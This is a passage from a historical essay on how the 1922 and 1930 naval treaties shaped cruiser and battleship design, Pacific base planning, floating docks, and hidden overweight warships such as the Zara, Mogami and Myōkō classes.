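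Sims and colleagues have little doubt that without the 1930 treaty the US Navy would have built better 8-inch cruisers instead of the *Brooklyn*, which makes that ship one of the clearest cases of a limit producing a design. The design proved useful, since captains liked the fast-firing guns and the navy based both of its main wartime cruiser classes on the hull.

Britain followed reluctantly. According to Time's *The Commons*, the First Lord told Parliament that Britain had built small cruisers in the hope that others would do the same, and that it would now build larger ones. The first two, the *Southampton* and *Newcastle*, each displaced 9,100 tons and carried twelve 6-inch guns. The treaty limit on the number of 8-inch cruisers had started a second race in 6-inch cruisers.

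### Wearing down a larger fleet

The London treaty also reduced the three battle fleets to fifteen American ships, fifteen British and nine Japanese. By the Japanese navy's 1.5-to-1 rule, an attacker would need 13.5 ships to beat nine. If Japan could sink two of the fifteen American battleships as they crossed the Pacific, the remaining thirteen would be too few by this rule, and Japan could win the main battle. This calculation assumes that Japan lost nothing and that ships on both sides were equally good. Still, it shows why the Japanese navy put so much effort into weapons that could sink a few battleships before the main battle.

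Submarines were to attack first. Suetsugu, who commanded a submarine squadron in the 1920s, wanted them to watch the enemy's harbours, follow the fleet when it left and attack it repeatedly. This required submarines that could cross an ocean. The *I-1*, which entered service in 1926, could travel about 24,000 nautical miles at 10 knots, several times the distance from Japan to California.

The 1930 treaty banned submarines from sinking merchant ships without first getting their crews to safety, but the ban hardly affected a plan aimed at warships. The plan's main weakness was that a submerged submarine was much slower than a battle fleet. During the war Japanese submarines sank the carrier *Wasp* and finished off the damaged *Yorktown*, but they never wore down an advancing fleet as Suetsugu had hoped.

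Cruisers and destroyers would then attack at night with torpedoes. Darkness helped the weaker side because it forced ships to fight at close range, where the longer range of a larger battle line counted for less. The navy trained hard for this and accepted the risks. In August 1927, the fleet, commanded by Katō Kanji, practised a night attack without lights off Mihonoseki. Two cruisers collided with two destroyers, and about 120 men died.

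The treaties did not limit torpedoes, so Japanese designers put as many as they could on each ship. The *Fubuki*-class destroyers of the late 1920s had nine tubes, with spare torpedoes to reload them. The *Mogami* had twelve. Under the same treaties, American designers left torpedo tubes off the *New Orleans* class of heavy cruisers because war games suggested that a cruiser would rarely get to use them.

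Japan's best torpedo was the Type 93, which the navy adopted in 1933. An ordinary torpedo burned its fuel in compressed air, which is nearly four-fifths nitrogen. Nitrogen does not help fuel burn, and it left a visible trail of bubbles. The Type 93 used pure oxygen, so the same tank held almost five times as much oxygen, and most of the exhaust dissolved in the sea. Pure oxygen brought a risk of explosion, which engineers reduced by removing sharp bends and grease from the pipes and by starting the engine on air before switching gradually to oxygen.

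The resulting torpedo could run about 20,000 metres at 48 knots, or 40,000 metres at 36, and carried a warhead of nearly half a ton. The standard American destroyer torpedo ran about 5,500 metres at 45 knots.

The torpedo was less useful at its longest range. At 36 knots it took 36 minutes to cover 40,000 metres, while a fleet at 20 knots would move twelve nautical miles. To hit anything, the Japanese would have had to fire dozens at once and hope that the enemy held its course. The torpedo was formidable at night and at shorter range. Sims and colleagues credit it with sinking nine of the ten cruisers that the United States lost in the war, but that count is too high. Aircraft torpedoes sank the *Chicago*, for instance, and a submarine sank the *Juneau*.

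Torpedoes were only partly a substitute for battleships. The fleet faction saw torpedoes and night training as ways to make up for a poor ratio, but the navy had relied on torpedo attacks since its wars with China and Russia. It began work on the oxygen torpedo in 1928, after an officer mistakenly reported that the British already had one. The 1930 limits therefore did not start the project, although they gave the navy more reason to finish it.

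### Ships that could not stay upright

The treaty made it harder to fit these weapons on new destroyers. It allowed Japan to use only 16 per cent of its destroyer tonnage, or 16,880 tons, for ships of more than 1,500 tons. That was enough for about ten *Fubuki*s, and Japan already had about twenty built or building, which it could keep but not add to. For the next class, the *Hatsuharu*, the designers tried to fit nine torpedo tubes and five of the *Fubuki*'s six guns on a ship of about 1,400 tons.

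They tried something similar with ships of under 600 tons, which the treaty exempted from all limits. The *Tomozuru* was a torpedo boat designed for 535 tons, with three 5-inch guns and four torpedo tubes. Guns and tubes sit high in a ship, and weight high up makes the ship slower to right itself when it rolls. On 12 March 1934, a few weeks after entering service, the *Tomozuru* capsized in a storm off Sasebo, and 100 of the 113 men aboard died.

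The navy then checked the stability of its other ships. It took guns and torpedo tubes off the *Tomozuru*'s sisters and the *Hatsuharu*s and added ballast low in their hulls. The *Mogami* proved dangerously unstable on its trials in 1935, and firing its guns opened welded seams and bent the hull enough to jam the turrets. After repairs it weighed 11,200 standard tons instead of the announced 8,500, and its speed had fallen from 37 knots to 35.

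The treaties were not solely to blame. The US Navy had overloaded its *Omaha*-class cruisers before any treaty by raising the number of guns from eight to twelve during construction, and the ships leaked and took water over the bow. The *Salt Lake City* had the opposite fault from the *Tomozuru*. It carried less weight high up than its designers expected, and it righted itself so violently that it snapped a topmast in 1931. British and American designers worked under the same limits as the Japanese without losing a ship this way. Japan had trouble because its admirals wanted each ship to be better armed than its foreign equivalent, and the treaty ruled out the usual solution of building a bigger ship.

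On 26 September 1935 the Fourth Fleet, a force assembled for exercises, ran into a typhoon east of Japan. The waves tore the bows off two *Fubuki*-class destroyers and damaged many other ships, including the *Mogami*, the *Myōkō* and the carrier *Ryūjō*. Fifty-four men died. The main problem this time was hull strength rather than stability. To save weight, the designers had built the hulls too lightly, and the navy spent the next few years strengthening them.

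## Working with fixed bases and ageing battleships

Designers of new cruisers and destroyers could start from scratch, but two other parts of the Washington treaty froze the existing bases in the western Pacific and the battleships that each navy had kept.

### The fortification clause

Article XIX obliged the United States, the British Empire and Japan to leave their bases and fortifications in certain Pacific territories as they stood in February 1922. The freeze also applied to any Pacific islands the three might acquire later. The table is based on the text in Harding and Hughes.

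| | Frozen | Exempt |
|---|---|---|
| United States | the Philippines, Guam, the Aleutians and other Pacific islands | Hawaii, and islands next to the coasts of the United States, Alaska and the Panama Canal Zone |
| British Empire | Hong Kong, and islands east of 110° east | islands next to Canada, Australia and its territories, New Zealand |
| Japan | the Kuriles, Bonins, Amami-Oshima, Ryukyus, Formosa and Pescadores | the home islands |

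In the territories covered by the freeze, a government could not build new bases or fortifications, expand its facilities for repairing and maintaining ships, or strengthen coast defences. It could still replace worn-out weapons and equipment at the usual peacetime rate.

The British line left out Singapore, which lies at about 104° east. In *Some Effects of the Washington Conference on American Naval Strategy*, Schofield (1923) told an audience of army officers that the Admiralty had decided five months before the conference to develop a base there, and that nobody at Washington ever discussed freezing it. A League of Nations mandate separately banned bases on Japan's Marshall, Caroline and Mariana islands, which lay across the route from Hawaii to Manila.

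The clause froze facilities on land but did not limit forces. Schofield, a navy captain, found nothing in it that stopped the United States from keeping any number of submarines and aircraft in the Philippines. A repair ship that spent the summer at Manila was probably legal too. A large floating dock moored there permanently would have been harder to justify, since it would serve the same purpose as a new dry dock ashore. But the navy could build such a dock in California and tow it west once a war began, because Article XXII let a member at war suspend most of the treaty.

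The General Board worried that the freeze would spread. Braisted reports that before the 1927 Geneva conference, the Board expected Japan to ask to extend the freeze to Hawaii, and perhaps even Panama. The Board hoped the British would help resist this for the sake of Singapore.

### A fleet without a harbour

Schofield did not expect to have a real naval base closer to Manila than San Francisco, about 6,200 nautical miles away. Pearl Harbor would have docks and workshops, but no protected harbour big enough for the whole fleet, so many ships would have to lie in open water, where serious repairs would be impossible.

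Schofield estimated that the American fleet, including the tankers, supply ships and transports that followed it, would number at least 600 vessels. In cruising formation, they would fill a circle 40 miles across. If Japanese troops already held every suitable harbour in the Far East, the Americans would have to fight Japan's army, "which is great, with our ships, which are few". They could lose their lead in battleships before they met the Japanese fleet.

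In 1923 Schofield proposed getting to Manila quickly. He wanted a garrison that could hold Manila Bay for two months, artillery and stores waiting on the fortified island of Corregidor, and an army force ready to sail at 48 hours' notice. At ten knots the crossing from San Francisco takes 26 days, which would leave about five weeks to assemble the ships. Some of this was hard to reconcile with the treaty's ban on any increase in coast defences, a difficulty Schofield did not mention. He rejected capturing the islands along the way one by one, but admitted that the army and navy might be forced to do it.

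The army never provided a garrison of that strength. Andrade's 1966 thesis, *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937*, reports that by October 1930 the army had only 11,000 men in the Philippines, and the General Board thought it could not count on them to hold the islands. Naval planners already had contingency plans that assumed Japan would take the Philippines first. The fleet would then have to retake them, a much bigger job, and would need somewhere to refuel and repair its ships along the way.

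### Longer range and fuel at sea

The simplest way to cope with having few bases was to visit them less often. Oil made this easier because it carried a ship farther than coal, and crews could pump it from one ship to another. Six of the eighteen American battleships still burned coal in 1923, and Congress paid to convert them to oil in the mid-1920s. One was the *Texas*, whose modernisation cost $3,477,000, nearly a third of the ship's original price, according to battleshiptexas.info. The ship got different boilers but kept its old engines.

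Submarines grew for the same reason. Schofield said that Japan had switched immediately after the conference to larger cruisers and submarines with longer ranges. He thought this a sensible response, since each country had denied the other its outlying bases. He wanted the US Navy to build "cruiser submarines" that could watch the western Pacific for long periods, and by 1930 it had three very large ones, the *Argonaut*, *Narwhal* and *Nautilus*.

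Refuelling at sea needed only tankers, hoses and practice, and the treaty limited none of these. The US Navy had already done it in 1917, when the tanker *Maumee*, with the young Chester Nimitz as executive officer, refuelled destroyers crossing the Atlantic. In 1923 Schofield still spoke of the method as something that might become important. Large ships were harder to refuel because two heavy hulls steaming side by side can easily collide. The navy had no settled routine for refuelling battleships and carriers alongside a tanker until about 1939, when Nimitz, by then an admiral, ran a series of trials. The *Cimarron*, the first of a class of 18-knot tankers, joined the fleet the same year.

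### A base that could move forward

War Plan Orange also came to include a mobile base. The Americans would bring the stores, workshops, repair ships and docks needed to turn an empty harbour into a working base soon after capturing it. Very little of this existed when war came. According to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Building the Navy's Bases*, in 1940 the navy had no properly equipped advance base except Pearl Harbor.

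Dry docks were the hardest part to improvise. Workers usually need a ship out of the water to repair a hole well below the waterline, and without a dock nearby the ship might have to go back to California. A floating dock is a steel trough with tanks in its floor and walls. The crew floods the tanks until the trough sinks low enough for a ship to enter, then pumps them out to raise the dock and the ship together.

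Naval Historical Center's *Building the Navy's Bases in World War II*, a chapter of the same official history, traces how slowly the navy acquired docks that could follow a fleet. The navy had two steel floating docks from the start of the century, but neither was suited to moving with ships. One of them, the *Dewey*, had been in the Philippines since long before the treaty, which let it stay. It could lift 16,000 tons, enough for a cruiser but too little for any American battleship.

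The Bureau of Yards and Docks, which built the navy's shore facilities, studied mobile docks through the 1920s and in 1933 got the money to build one, the ARD-1. It had a ship's bow for easier towing and a hinged gate at the stern. It also had its own generators, pumps, workshops and crew quarters, so it was the first dock in any navy that could go with a fleet to remote waters and operate there on its own. But it could lift only 2,200 tons, enough for a destroyer or a submarine.

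In 1935 the bureau obtained $10 million for the ARD-3, a dock of the same kind that could lift any warship afloat. It would have been 1,027 feet long and 165 feet wide. The shipyards' bids were too high and the bureau could not get the extra money, so it dropped the project, although the plans were complete.

| Dock | Lift in tons | Money | Position in December 1941 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana dock | 18,000 | about 1900 | at Pearl Harbor since 1940 |
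| *Dewey* | 16,000 | about 1903 | in the Philippines |
| ARD-1 | 2,200 | 1933 | at Pearl Harbor |
| ARD-2 and ARD-5 | 3,500 | 1940 | under construction |
| ARD-3 | any warship | $10 million in 1935, not enough | complete plans, no dock |
| Sectional docks for capital ships | 55,000 or 90,000 | 1942 | unfinished studies |

The engineers also considered docks in several sections, which tugs could tow separately and crews could join on arrival. A single torpedo would then be less likely to destroy the whole dock. They did not finish a design before the war, mainly because the navy's ship designers wanted stiffer joints than anyone could practicably build. After Pearl Harbor the ship designers accepted joints with about a quarter of the bending strength of the largest ship the dock might hold, and contractors built 58 sections. The navy could have relaxed this requirement sooner, though it would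 still have needed the money.

### Kuehn's argument about Article XIX

The historian John Kuehn argues that this clause, Article XIX, shaped the American fleet more than the tonnage limits did. In *Agents of Innovation*, a U.S. Naval Institute interview about his book of the same name, he says it pushed the navy to plan a fleet that could operate almost independently of land bases, advancing from island to island to retake the Philippines and then strangle Japan's economy. On this view, the lack of bases affected what nearly every ship had to be able to do, whereas the tonnage limits determined how large the fleet could be.

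Kuehn's evidence comes from the General Board. Soon after the conference, the Board wrote a one-sheet "U.S. Naval Policy" that explicitly started from the treaty, and the navy distributed it throughout the fleet. The Board meant the policy to last ten years, with annual reviews. The Board also came to especially favor the floating docks. This shows that the admirals worked out the treaty's consequences with some care.

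But Kuehn claims only that the navy had a blueprint by 1941, and concedes that it lacked most of the ships and systems. In *Agents of Innovation*, a review of the book, Pearlman (2010) goes further and says Kuehn proves "hands down" that the treaty made the navy stronger by 1941. The navy's record on docks does not support that claim, because after nineteen years it had built only one that could follow the fleet, and that dock could not lift a cruiser.

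Andrade objects that the navy would not have got its bases even without any restriction, because he considers it certain that Congress would have refused the money. Hughes had believed much the same when he gave the bases up. Events after the freeze ended support them both. In 1939, more than two years after the treaty expired, the House of Representatives rejected $5 million for improving the harbour at Guam.

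If Andrade is right, the American fleet would have lacked developed bases in the Pacific even without Article XIX. The clause could still have mattered by changing what officers expected. An admiral who thinks Congress may fund a base at Guam next year has a reason to keep asking for it and to put off designing floating docks. Because the ban lasted until 1936, officers could no longer hope for that funding in the near term.

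I would be a mistake to lean on this too heavily, because the timing fits it only loosely.

Schofield knew about the ban in 1923, and he responded by proposing a dash to Manila. Studies of mobile docks began around 1920, before the treaty, and the first dock wasn't funded until eleven years after it. The ban probably made naval officers think harder about a mobile base, but it did little to persuade Congress to pay for one.

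### What navies could change on an old battleship

The treaty's reconstruction clause also let navies rebuild the battleships they kept, but only to protect them against air and submarine attack, and with no more than 3,000 tons added to each. They could thicken decks against bombs and fit bulges against torpedoes. A bulge is an extra compartment along the outside of the hull that makes a torpedo explode farther from the ship's vital parts. The clause barred changes to the side armour and to the calibre, number and "general type of mounting" of the main guns. But France and Italy could improve their ships' armour and fit larger guns, up to 16 inches, and Britain could finish work it had already begun on the armour of the *Renown*.

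The American battleships needed modernising. Schofield thought that only five of the eighteen had suitable underwater protection, and that two torpedoes would disable any of the others. U.S. Naval Institute's *Great Britain* (1924) relays complaints from Admiral Coontz, the fleet's commander, that the battle fleet could not manoeuvre at more than 10 knots and that thirteen of its older ships needed modern machinery, anti-aircraft equipment and guns that could point higher. Schofield assumed that the ships would have to last until 1934 without replacement, and the London treaty then extended the pause in building.

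The clause was ambiguous about new engines and higher-pointing guns. It could be read strictly as banning both, because neither protected a ship from aircraft or submarines, or leniently as allowing both, because neither was on the list of forbidden changes.

### The quarrel over gun elevation

Battleship guns fired farther the higher they could point. When the United States designed its older battleships, it did not seriously consider using aircraft to see where the shells fell, so it gave the guns only enough elevation to reach about 20,000 yards. By 1923 aircraft could direct effective fire at more than 30,000 yards, but only five of the eighteen American battleships could shoot that far. Schofield calculated that at ranges of 20,000 to 24,000 yards the British fleet, supposedly equal to the American one, had an advantage of eleven to eight.

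The dispute with Britain began when Hughes mistakenly said, in a speech at New Haven in December 1922, that the British had increased the elevation of the guns on a considerable number of their ships. He was relying on the Navy Department, according to a newspaper report in the National Library of New Zealand. The New Zealand Herald (1923) reported that the British government replied in March 1923 that it had never altered the elevation of the guns on any capital ship since the ship entered service, and that Hughes withdrew his statement. Also that month, the British ambassador appealed to the State Department to leave the American guns as they were.

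The Navy Department still wanted to increase the elevation of the guns on thirteen ships. In April, Papers Past's *Gun Elevations* reported that the State and Navy Departments were clashing over this and that President Harding would have to decide. In Hansard (1924), a minister confirmed that Britain had protested to the United States, and was protesting to Japan, about both gun elevation and spending to increase the range of capital ships.

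Papers Past's *The American Navy* summarises a letter on the question that Hughes sent to Congress in January 1925. Britain considered raising the guns' elevation a major alteration and therefore illegal, while Japan considered it minor and legal. Hughes agreed with Japan but feared that the change would revive competition. The words "general type of mounting" support Hughes's view, since a turret with higher-pointing guns is still the same type of turret. The British had a better case under the rule that reconstruction must be for defence against aircraft and submarines.

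President Coolidge thought the legal question hardly mattered. In *Excerpts of the President's News Conference* (Coolidge, 1925), he told reporters that arms limitation depended on public support, and that looking for technical ways around the treaty would wear that support away. He did not consider $8 million a large sum for raising the guns, but he opposed the work. Schofield, by contrast, had argued that the treaty ended competition "along certain specified lines" and left it open along all others, and that everyone at Washington had expected the navies to go on improving their ships. Whether raising the guns was a loophole depends on which of them described the treaty's purpose correctly. The British clearly thought they had closed off this kind of competition.

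The House of Representatives rejected the plan in 1926. By January 1927, according to the Poverty Bay Herald's *U.S.A. Sea Power* (1927), members who had opposed it were changing their minds, and a committee argued that foreign building programmes had upset the treaty's ratios. The *Nevada* went into the dockyard that August.

### The *Nevada* and the *Haruna*

The *Nevada* came out of its refit in January 1930 with new engines and boilers, thicker deck armour and guns that could elevate to 30 degrees, according to Navypedia. The turbines came from the *North Dakota*, a battleship that the treaty had condemned. In the January 1927 plan, the expected range of the *Nevada*'s guns was about 34,000 yards. The Naval Historical Center adds that the ship got modern fire control, two aircraft catapults and more anti-aircraft guns, and that the new protection widened it to nearly 108 feet.

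NavWeaps reports that the navy raised the guns of the *Pennsylvania* class to 30 degrees as well, but not those of the *Texas* and *New York*. The *Pennsylvania* spent two years in the yard at a cost of $7.5 million, according to Marine Review's *Modernizing Our Battleships Strengthens Naval Forces* (1931). That was a quarter of the $30 million that Schofield had estimated in 1923 would modernise the whole battle fleet.

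Japan began rebuilding its battle fleet in 1924 with the battlecruiser *Haruna*. According to Osprey Publishing's *The Reconstruction of the Battle Fleet of the Imperial Japanese Navy*, the designers strengthened the decks and underwater protection but had to leave the propulsion alone to comply with the treaty. The heavier ship was slower, and in 1931 the navy reclassified it as a battleship. Under the same treaty clause, the Americans had meanwhile given the *Nevada* new engines.

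The powers informally agreed at London in 1930 to allow more extensive work. Japan then rebuilt the *Haruna* again, with engines more than twice as powerful.

| | *Nevada*, before | *Nevada*, 1930 | *Haruna*, before | *Haruna*, 1928 | *Haruna*, 1935 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tons | 27,500 | about 29,000 | 27,500 | about 29,300 | about 32,000 |
| Engine horsepower | 26,500 | 25,000 | 64,000 | 64,000 | 136,000 |
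| Speed in knots | 20.5 | 20.5 | 27.5 | about 26 | about 30 |

The "before" tonnages are the old national ratings, so the increases are approximate. The *Nevada* and the *Haruna* as rebuilt in 1928 seem to have stayed well within the 3,000-ton allowance. As rebuilt in 1935, the *Haruna* was about 4,500 tons over its original rating, and the informal agreement at London had not changed the written limit.

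According to Osprey Publishing, the added armour and bulges may have done little to improve Japan's old ships, because their dated designs left little scope for it. American experience partly supports this view. Japanese aircraft sank the *Nevada* and its sister, the *Oklahoma*, at Pearl Harbor. The US Navy salvaged the *Nevada*, but its flooding showed that the watertight compartments of older battleships were unlikely to hold, even after a reconstruction meant to protect them from bombs and torpedoes.

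## Cheating and how it was handled

*Haruna*'s 1935 reconstruction exceeded the written limit, but the other navies had already informally agreed to allow more extensive work. Other ships exceeded the limits without such agreement, mostly by weighing more than their owners admitted. The table lists the clearest cases first. References differ by several hundred tons on some of the actual weights.

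| Ships | Declared standard tons | Actual standard tons | Excess | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Zara* class, Italy (4) | 10,000 | 11,326 to 11,712 | 13 to 17% | cheating, planned from the start |
| *Mogami* class, Japan (4) | 8,500 | about 11,200 | 32% | cheating, plus weight growth |
| *Sōryū* and *Hiryū*, Japan | 10,050 | about 18,000 and 18,500 | about 80% | cheating, though finished after the treaty expired |
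| *Takao* class, Japan (4) | 9,850 | about 11,350 | 15% | cheating |
| *Myōkō* class, Japan (4) | 10,000 | 10,940 | 9% | weight growth, then cheating |
| *Akagi* and *Kaga*, Japan | 26,900 | over 30,000 | at least 11% | probably cheating |
| *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, US | 33,000 | about 36,000 | 9% | disputable reading |
| *Nelson*, Britain | 33,500 | more with water in its side compartments | unclear | disputable reading |

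The first British and American treaty cruisers, the *Kent* and the *Pensacola*, both came out under 10,000 tons.

### False figures and overweight ships

Italy's *Zara*-class cruisers are the clearest case of deliberate cheating. Some Italian officers thought the earlier *Trento* class too thinly armoured and asked for a ship with eight 8-inch guns, a speed of 32 knots and a belt of side armour almost 8 inches thick. The designers could not fit all this into the treaty limit of 10,000 tons, so the naval command let them exceed it but told them to save weight wherever they could. They reduced the belt to 5.9 inches and left out the torpedo tubes, but the ships were still at least 1,300 tons over the limit. The navy therefore knew before construction began that the ships would break the treaty.

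The *Mogami*s exceeded their declared weight partly because Japan gave a false figure and partly because the design went wrong. Japan announced 8,500 tons while its designers were working to 9,500. A 9,500-ton ship was legal, but declaring that weight for all four would have used up 4,000 more tons of Japan's light-cruiser allowance. Design mistakes and the repairs that followed the first ship's trials added another 1,700 tons. This added weight was accidental, but the London treaty required a new report of each ship's displacement on completion, and Japan never corrected the public figure.

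The *Myōkō*s probably became overweight by accident. The extra weight cut their range from 8,000 nautical miles to 7,000 and made them worse in rough seas, which no navy would have planned. An error of 9 per cent was also plausible at the time, since the American *Salt Lake City* was underweight by about as much.

But the accident does not excuse what Japan did afterwards. Under the Washington treaty, a new ship "shall be rated at its displacement tonnage when in the standard condition", so its finished weight counted, not its intended weight. That treaty did not require navies to report their cruisers, and Japan may have declared nothing when it completed the *Myōkō*s in 1928 and 1929. By 1930 it had misled the other powers, because its allowance under the London treaty was based on a weight of 10,000 tons for each ship. Between 1934 and 1936 the navy rebuilt the four ships, adding another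 680 tons to each, although it must have known they were already too heavy.

If MacDonald's figures are right, Japan's false declarations for the *Sōryū* and *Hiryū* were by far the largest. Other references put the two carriers nearer 16,000 and 17,000 tons, which is still more than 50 percent above what Japan declared. The *Sōryū* was already afloat a year before the treaty expired at the end of 1936, with a hull far too big for a 10,050-ton ship, so any right to add weight after the treaty expired would not explain its size.

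The declared weight of the *Akagi* and *Kaga* is suspicious for a different reason. Japan declared both ships at 26,900 tons, exactly 100 tons below the threshold above which it would have had to take two 8-inch guns off each. Declaring them at 30,000 tons would not have broken the limit on size, but Japan would have lost those guns and had at least 6,200 fewer tons of its carrier allowance left for later ships. Some of the unreported weight may have been added unintentionally during the conversions, which the designers were doing for the first time, but it is harder to believe that both ships came out just below the threshold by chance.

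### The *Lexington*s and the 3,000-ton clause

The US Navy justified the extra 3,000 tons on each of the *Lexington* and *Saratoga* by citing the reconstruction clause, which allowed that much added protection against air and submarine attack. It treated the two carriers as existing hulls under reconstruction and counted up to 3,000 tons of each ship's weight as such protection.

The argument was weak. The clause covers "retained" ships and "existing tonnage", which most naturally means ships already in service, and neither hull was close to finished in 1922. Article IX also set a separate limit for such conversions. The negotiators had chosen that limit, 33,000 tons, to suit the American ships, which would have made little sense if the real limit was 36,000.

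Even so, this does not seem like cheating, because the navy made its legal argument publicly and did not hide the weight. According to Naval Gazing, the navy listed the ships at 33,000 tons "with an asterisk" for almost their entire careers. No other government challenged the argument.

Leaving the 6,000 tons out of the count later made room for one more small carrier, the 14,700-ton *Wasp*, which the United States laid down in April 1936. If the two ships had counted at 36,000 tons each, the United States would have had only 8,900 tons of its carrier allowance left after the *Ranger*, *Yorktown* and *Enterprise*.

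### Water and ammunition

The *Nelson* had compartments along its sides that the crew could fill with water to absorb the explosion of a torpedo. The British left this water out of the ship's standard displacement. The treaty excluded only fuel and boiler water, which suggests that the protective water should have counted, but seawater let into a compartment is not obviously part of a ship's equipment or stores.

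The *Nelson* was 1,500 tons under the limit, which may have been enough to cover the water in its protective compartments. A layer 3 feet thick, 20 feet deep and 400 feet long on each side would weigh about 1,400 tons. The British could argue that the compartments were empty in peacetime, but the treaty limit applied to a ship equipped for war, when the crew would fill them. In the comments under its article, Naval Gazing calls keeping such compartments dry a "decent dodge". Leaving out the water was a loophole if the British designed the protection this way to save tonnage, but a disputable reading of the treaty if they would have chosen the design anyway.

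A reader's comment on the same page describes a less innocent method, in which American designers relabelled half of one cruiser class's ammunition storage as "emergency reserves". The treaty counted all ammunition that a ship was meant to carry in war. If the story is true, leaving out the weight of that ammunition was legal only if the navy intended to send those cruisers into battle with their magazines half empty.

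### What the extra weight was worth

The four *Myōkō*s and four *Takao*s were together about 9,160 tons heavier than the 80,000 tons the London treaty allowed for them. That excess was slightly less than the tonnage of a 10,000-ton cruiser, and 8.5 per cent of Japan's heavy-cruiser allowance. That figure excludes the four older heavy cruisers, which were probably somewhat overweight too. The *Mogami*s were another 10,800 tons over. The total excess of about 20,000 tons equals two large cruisers, or 5.4 per cent of everything the treaty allowed Japan in cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

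The Japanese navy had wanted 70 per cent of American heavy-cruiser tonnage and got 60.2 per cent, a shortfall of 17,600 tons. The hidden weight in the *Myōkō*s and *Takao*s made up about half of this and raised the ratio to 65 per cent. This was a real gain by the navy's own reasoning, which treated a few percentage points as the difference between winning and losing.

The excess tonnage was less useful than the same tonnage in new ships, because two extra cruisers could have been in two more places. Spread through a *Myōkō*, 940 extra tons made one ship somewhat stronger. A 4-inch belt 15 feet deep and as long as the *Myōkō*'s would weigh roughly 900 tons, and the designers would have had to give up something about that heavy to get back to 10,000 tons.

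A *Myōkō* was also 1,840 tons heavier than a *Pensacola*. About half of that difference came from Japan exceeding the limit, and the other half came from American designers being so cautious that they finished 900 tons below it. Better weight control in American design offices would have narrowed the gap about as much as full Japanese compliance.

The extra armour on Italy's four *Zara*-class cruisers was good protection against other cruisers, but three British battleships caught the *Zara* and the *Fiume* at close range off Cape Matapan in March 1941. Britain sank three of the four cruisers that night.

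Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019) argues that the treaties were useful even when countries cheated, because they kept the cheating small. An opponent would rather face a 12,000-ton cruiser that its owner calls 10,000 tons than a 20,000-ton ship with 10-inch guns. The argument fits the cruisers well because everyone could count hulls and guns, so a government that wanted to cheat had to understate its ships' weight, and could do so only until the official figure became absurd.

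By MacDonald's figures, the Japanese carriers *Sōryū* and *Hiryū* together exceeded their declared weight by about 16,400 tons, or a fifth of Japan's carrier allowance. But neither ship entered service while the treaty was in force, so foreigners had no chance to examine a finished one until Japan was no longer bound by the limits.

### How others found out

Observers could seldom prove from a cruiser's dimensions and draught that it was overweight. The Division of Naval Intelligence's *Atago-Takao* (1942), an American identification sheet, gives the *Takao* class a standard displacement of 9,850 tons, a waterline length of 650 feet, a beam of 62 feet 4 inches and a mean draught of 16 feet 5 inches. These figures are consistent, because a hull that fills slightly more than half of a box with those dimensions weighs about 9,850 tons. At its true weight, the ship would have floated a little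 less than two feet deeper, the same change that loading 1,500 tons of oil would cause.

A naval architect could instead judge whether the announced weight was possible. When intelligence officers told the Royal Navy's director of naval construction, its chief ship designer, in 1935 what Japan said the *Mogami* weighed, he replied that the Japanese "must be building their ships out of cardboard or lying". Britain's *Southampton* needed 9,100 tons to carry twelve 6-inch guns. Japan claimed that the *Mogami* carried three more guns and twelve large torpedo tubes, and was much faster, on 600 fewer tons. Naval Gazing guesses that a navy could hide an excess of perhaps 30 per cent before it became obvious, and the *Mogami*, which was just past that point, supports the guess. A 9 per cent excess like the *Myōkō*'s would have been much harder to spot this way.

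The best evidence came from an accident in August 1936, when a tank of aviation petrol exploded near the bow of the Italian cruiser *Gorizia*, the heaviest of the *Zara* class, as it returned from a naval review at Kiel. The ship put in at Tangier and then, on 25 August, at the British base of Gibraltar for repairs. British officials examined it in dry dock and concluded that it was well over 10,000 tons.

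A dry dock removes most of the guesswork because people can measure the hull below the waterline and calculate how much water it displaces at any draught, instead of assuming that it fills half a box. They still have to allow for fuel. The *Gorizia* could carry about 2,300 tons of oil, which was more than its 1,712 tons of illegal weight. But dockyard staff preparing a damaged ship for repair would normally need to know how much fuel it had.

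### Why governments rarely protested

The dockyard's findings went up the chain of command, but the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, never raised them with Rome, according to Last Stand on Zombie Island, a naval history blog. Britain made no formal complaint.

Eden had several likely reasons. The treaty had only four months left, the ship was five years old, and nobody expected Italy to remove armour from it. Italy's invasion of Ethiopia had just caused a serious crisis with Britain, which was trying to repair relations. Secrecy can hardly have been one of them, because the Italians knew that the British had docked their ship.

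The treaty also had no court and no penalty for an overweight ship, so a government that objected to an extra thousand tons on a cruiser had two unattractive options. Under Article XXI, a member that thought a "change of circumstances" had affected its security could call the others to a conference to reconsider the treaty. For Britain and the United States, that would have meant reopening the ratios, which the Japanese navy's hardliners wanted. The other option was to treat the breach as ending the agreement and start building without limits.

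Any dispute over carrier tonnage would have been awkward for the Americans, because a complaint that the *Akagi* weighed 30,000 tons rather than 26,900 would have invited questions about the asterisk next to the *Lexington*'s listed tonnage.

Governments did protest when the other side was acting openly. Britain objected to the American plan to increase the elevation of battleship guns, which Congress and the newspapers had discussed for years. Maurer reports in his chapter in Goldstein and Maurer that British officials also complained that the wider modernisation of the American battle fleet broke the treaty. Britain was therefore disputing the meaning of a clause with a friendly country while keeping quiet about a false declaration by Italy, an unfriendly one. This makes some sense, because the American plan was still undecided and a protest might have stopped it, whereas the *Gorizia*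 was already finished.

### What foreign planners assumed

The American sheet on the *Takao*s dates from October 1942, ten months into the war with Japan, and still lists a peacetime displacement figure that was about 1,500 tons too low. It was printed to help sailors and airmen recognise ships, and they had little use for a correct displacement. It is therefore weak evidence of what American designers believed, but it shows how long a false figure could last in an official publication.

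The United States and Britain designed the *Brooklyn* and the *Southampton* in response to the *Mogami*'s armament, which Japan had declared accurately. Neither navy built an 11,000-ton cruiser on the assumption that Japan had already done so.

Suspicion of Japan made little difference even in Britain, whose chief designer had all but called the Japanese liars in 1935. In March 1936 Britain signed the second London treaty, which limited new cruisers to 8,000 tons and 6.1-inch guns, according to Naval Gazing. The new tonnage limit was 2,000 tons lower than the one Britain had reason to think Japan was breaking. The treaty let its members exceed the new limits if an outsider built bigger ships, so Britain was not relying on Japanese honesty. But the British evidently thought the savings from smaller cruisers were worth more than matching a few overweight ones.

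### The argument for inspection

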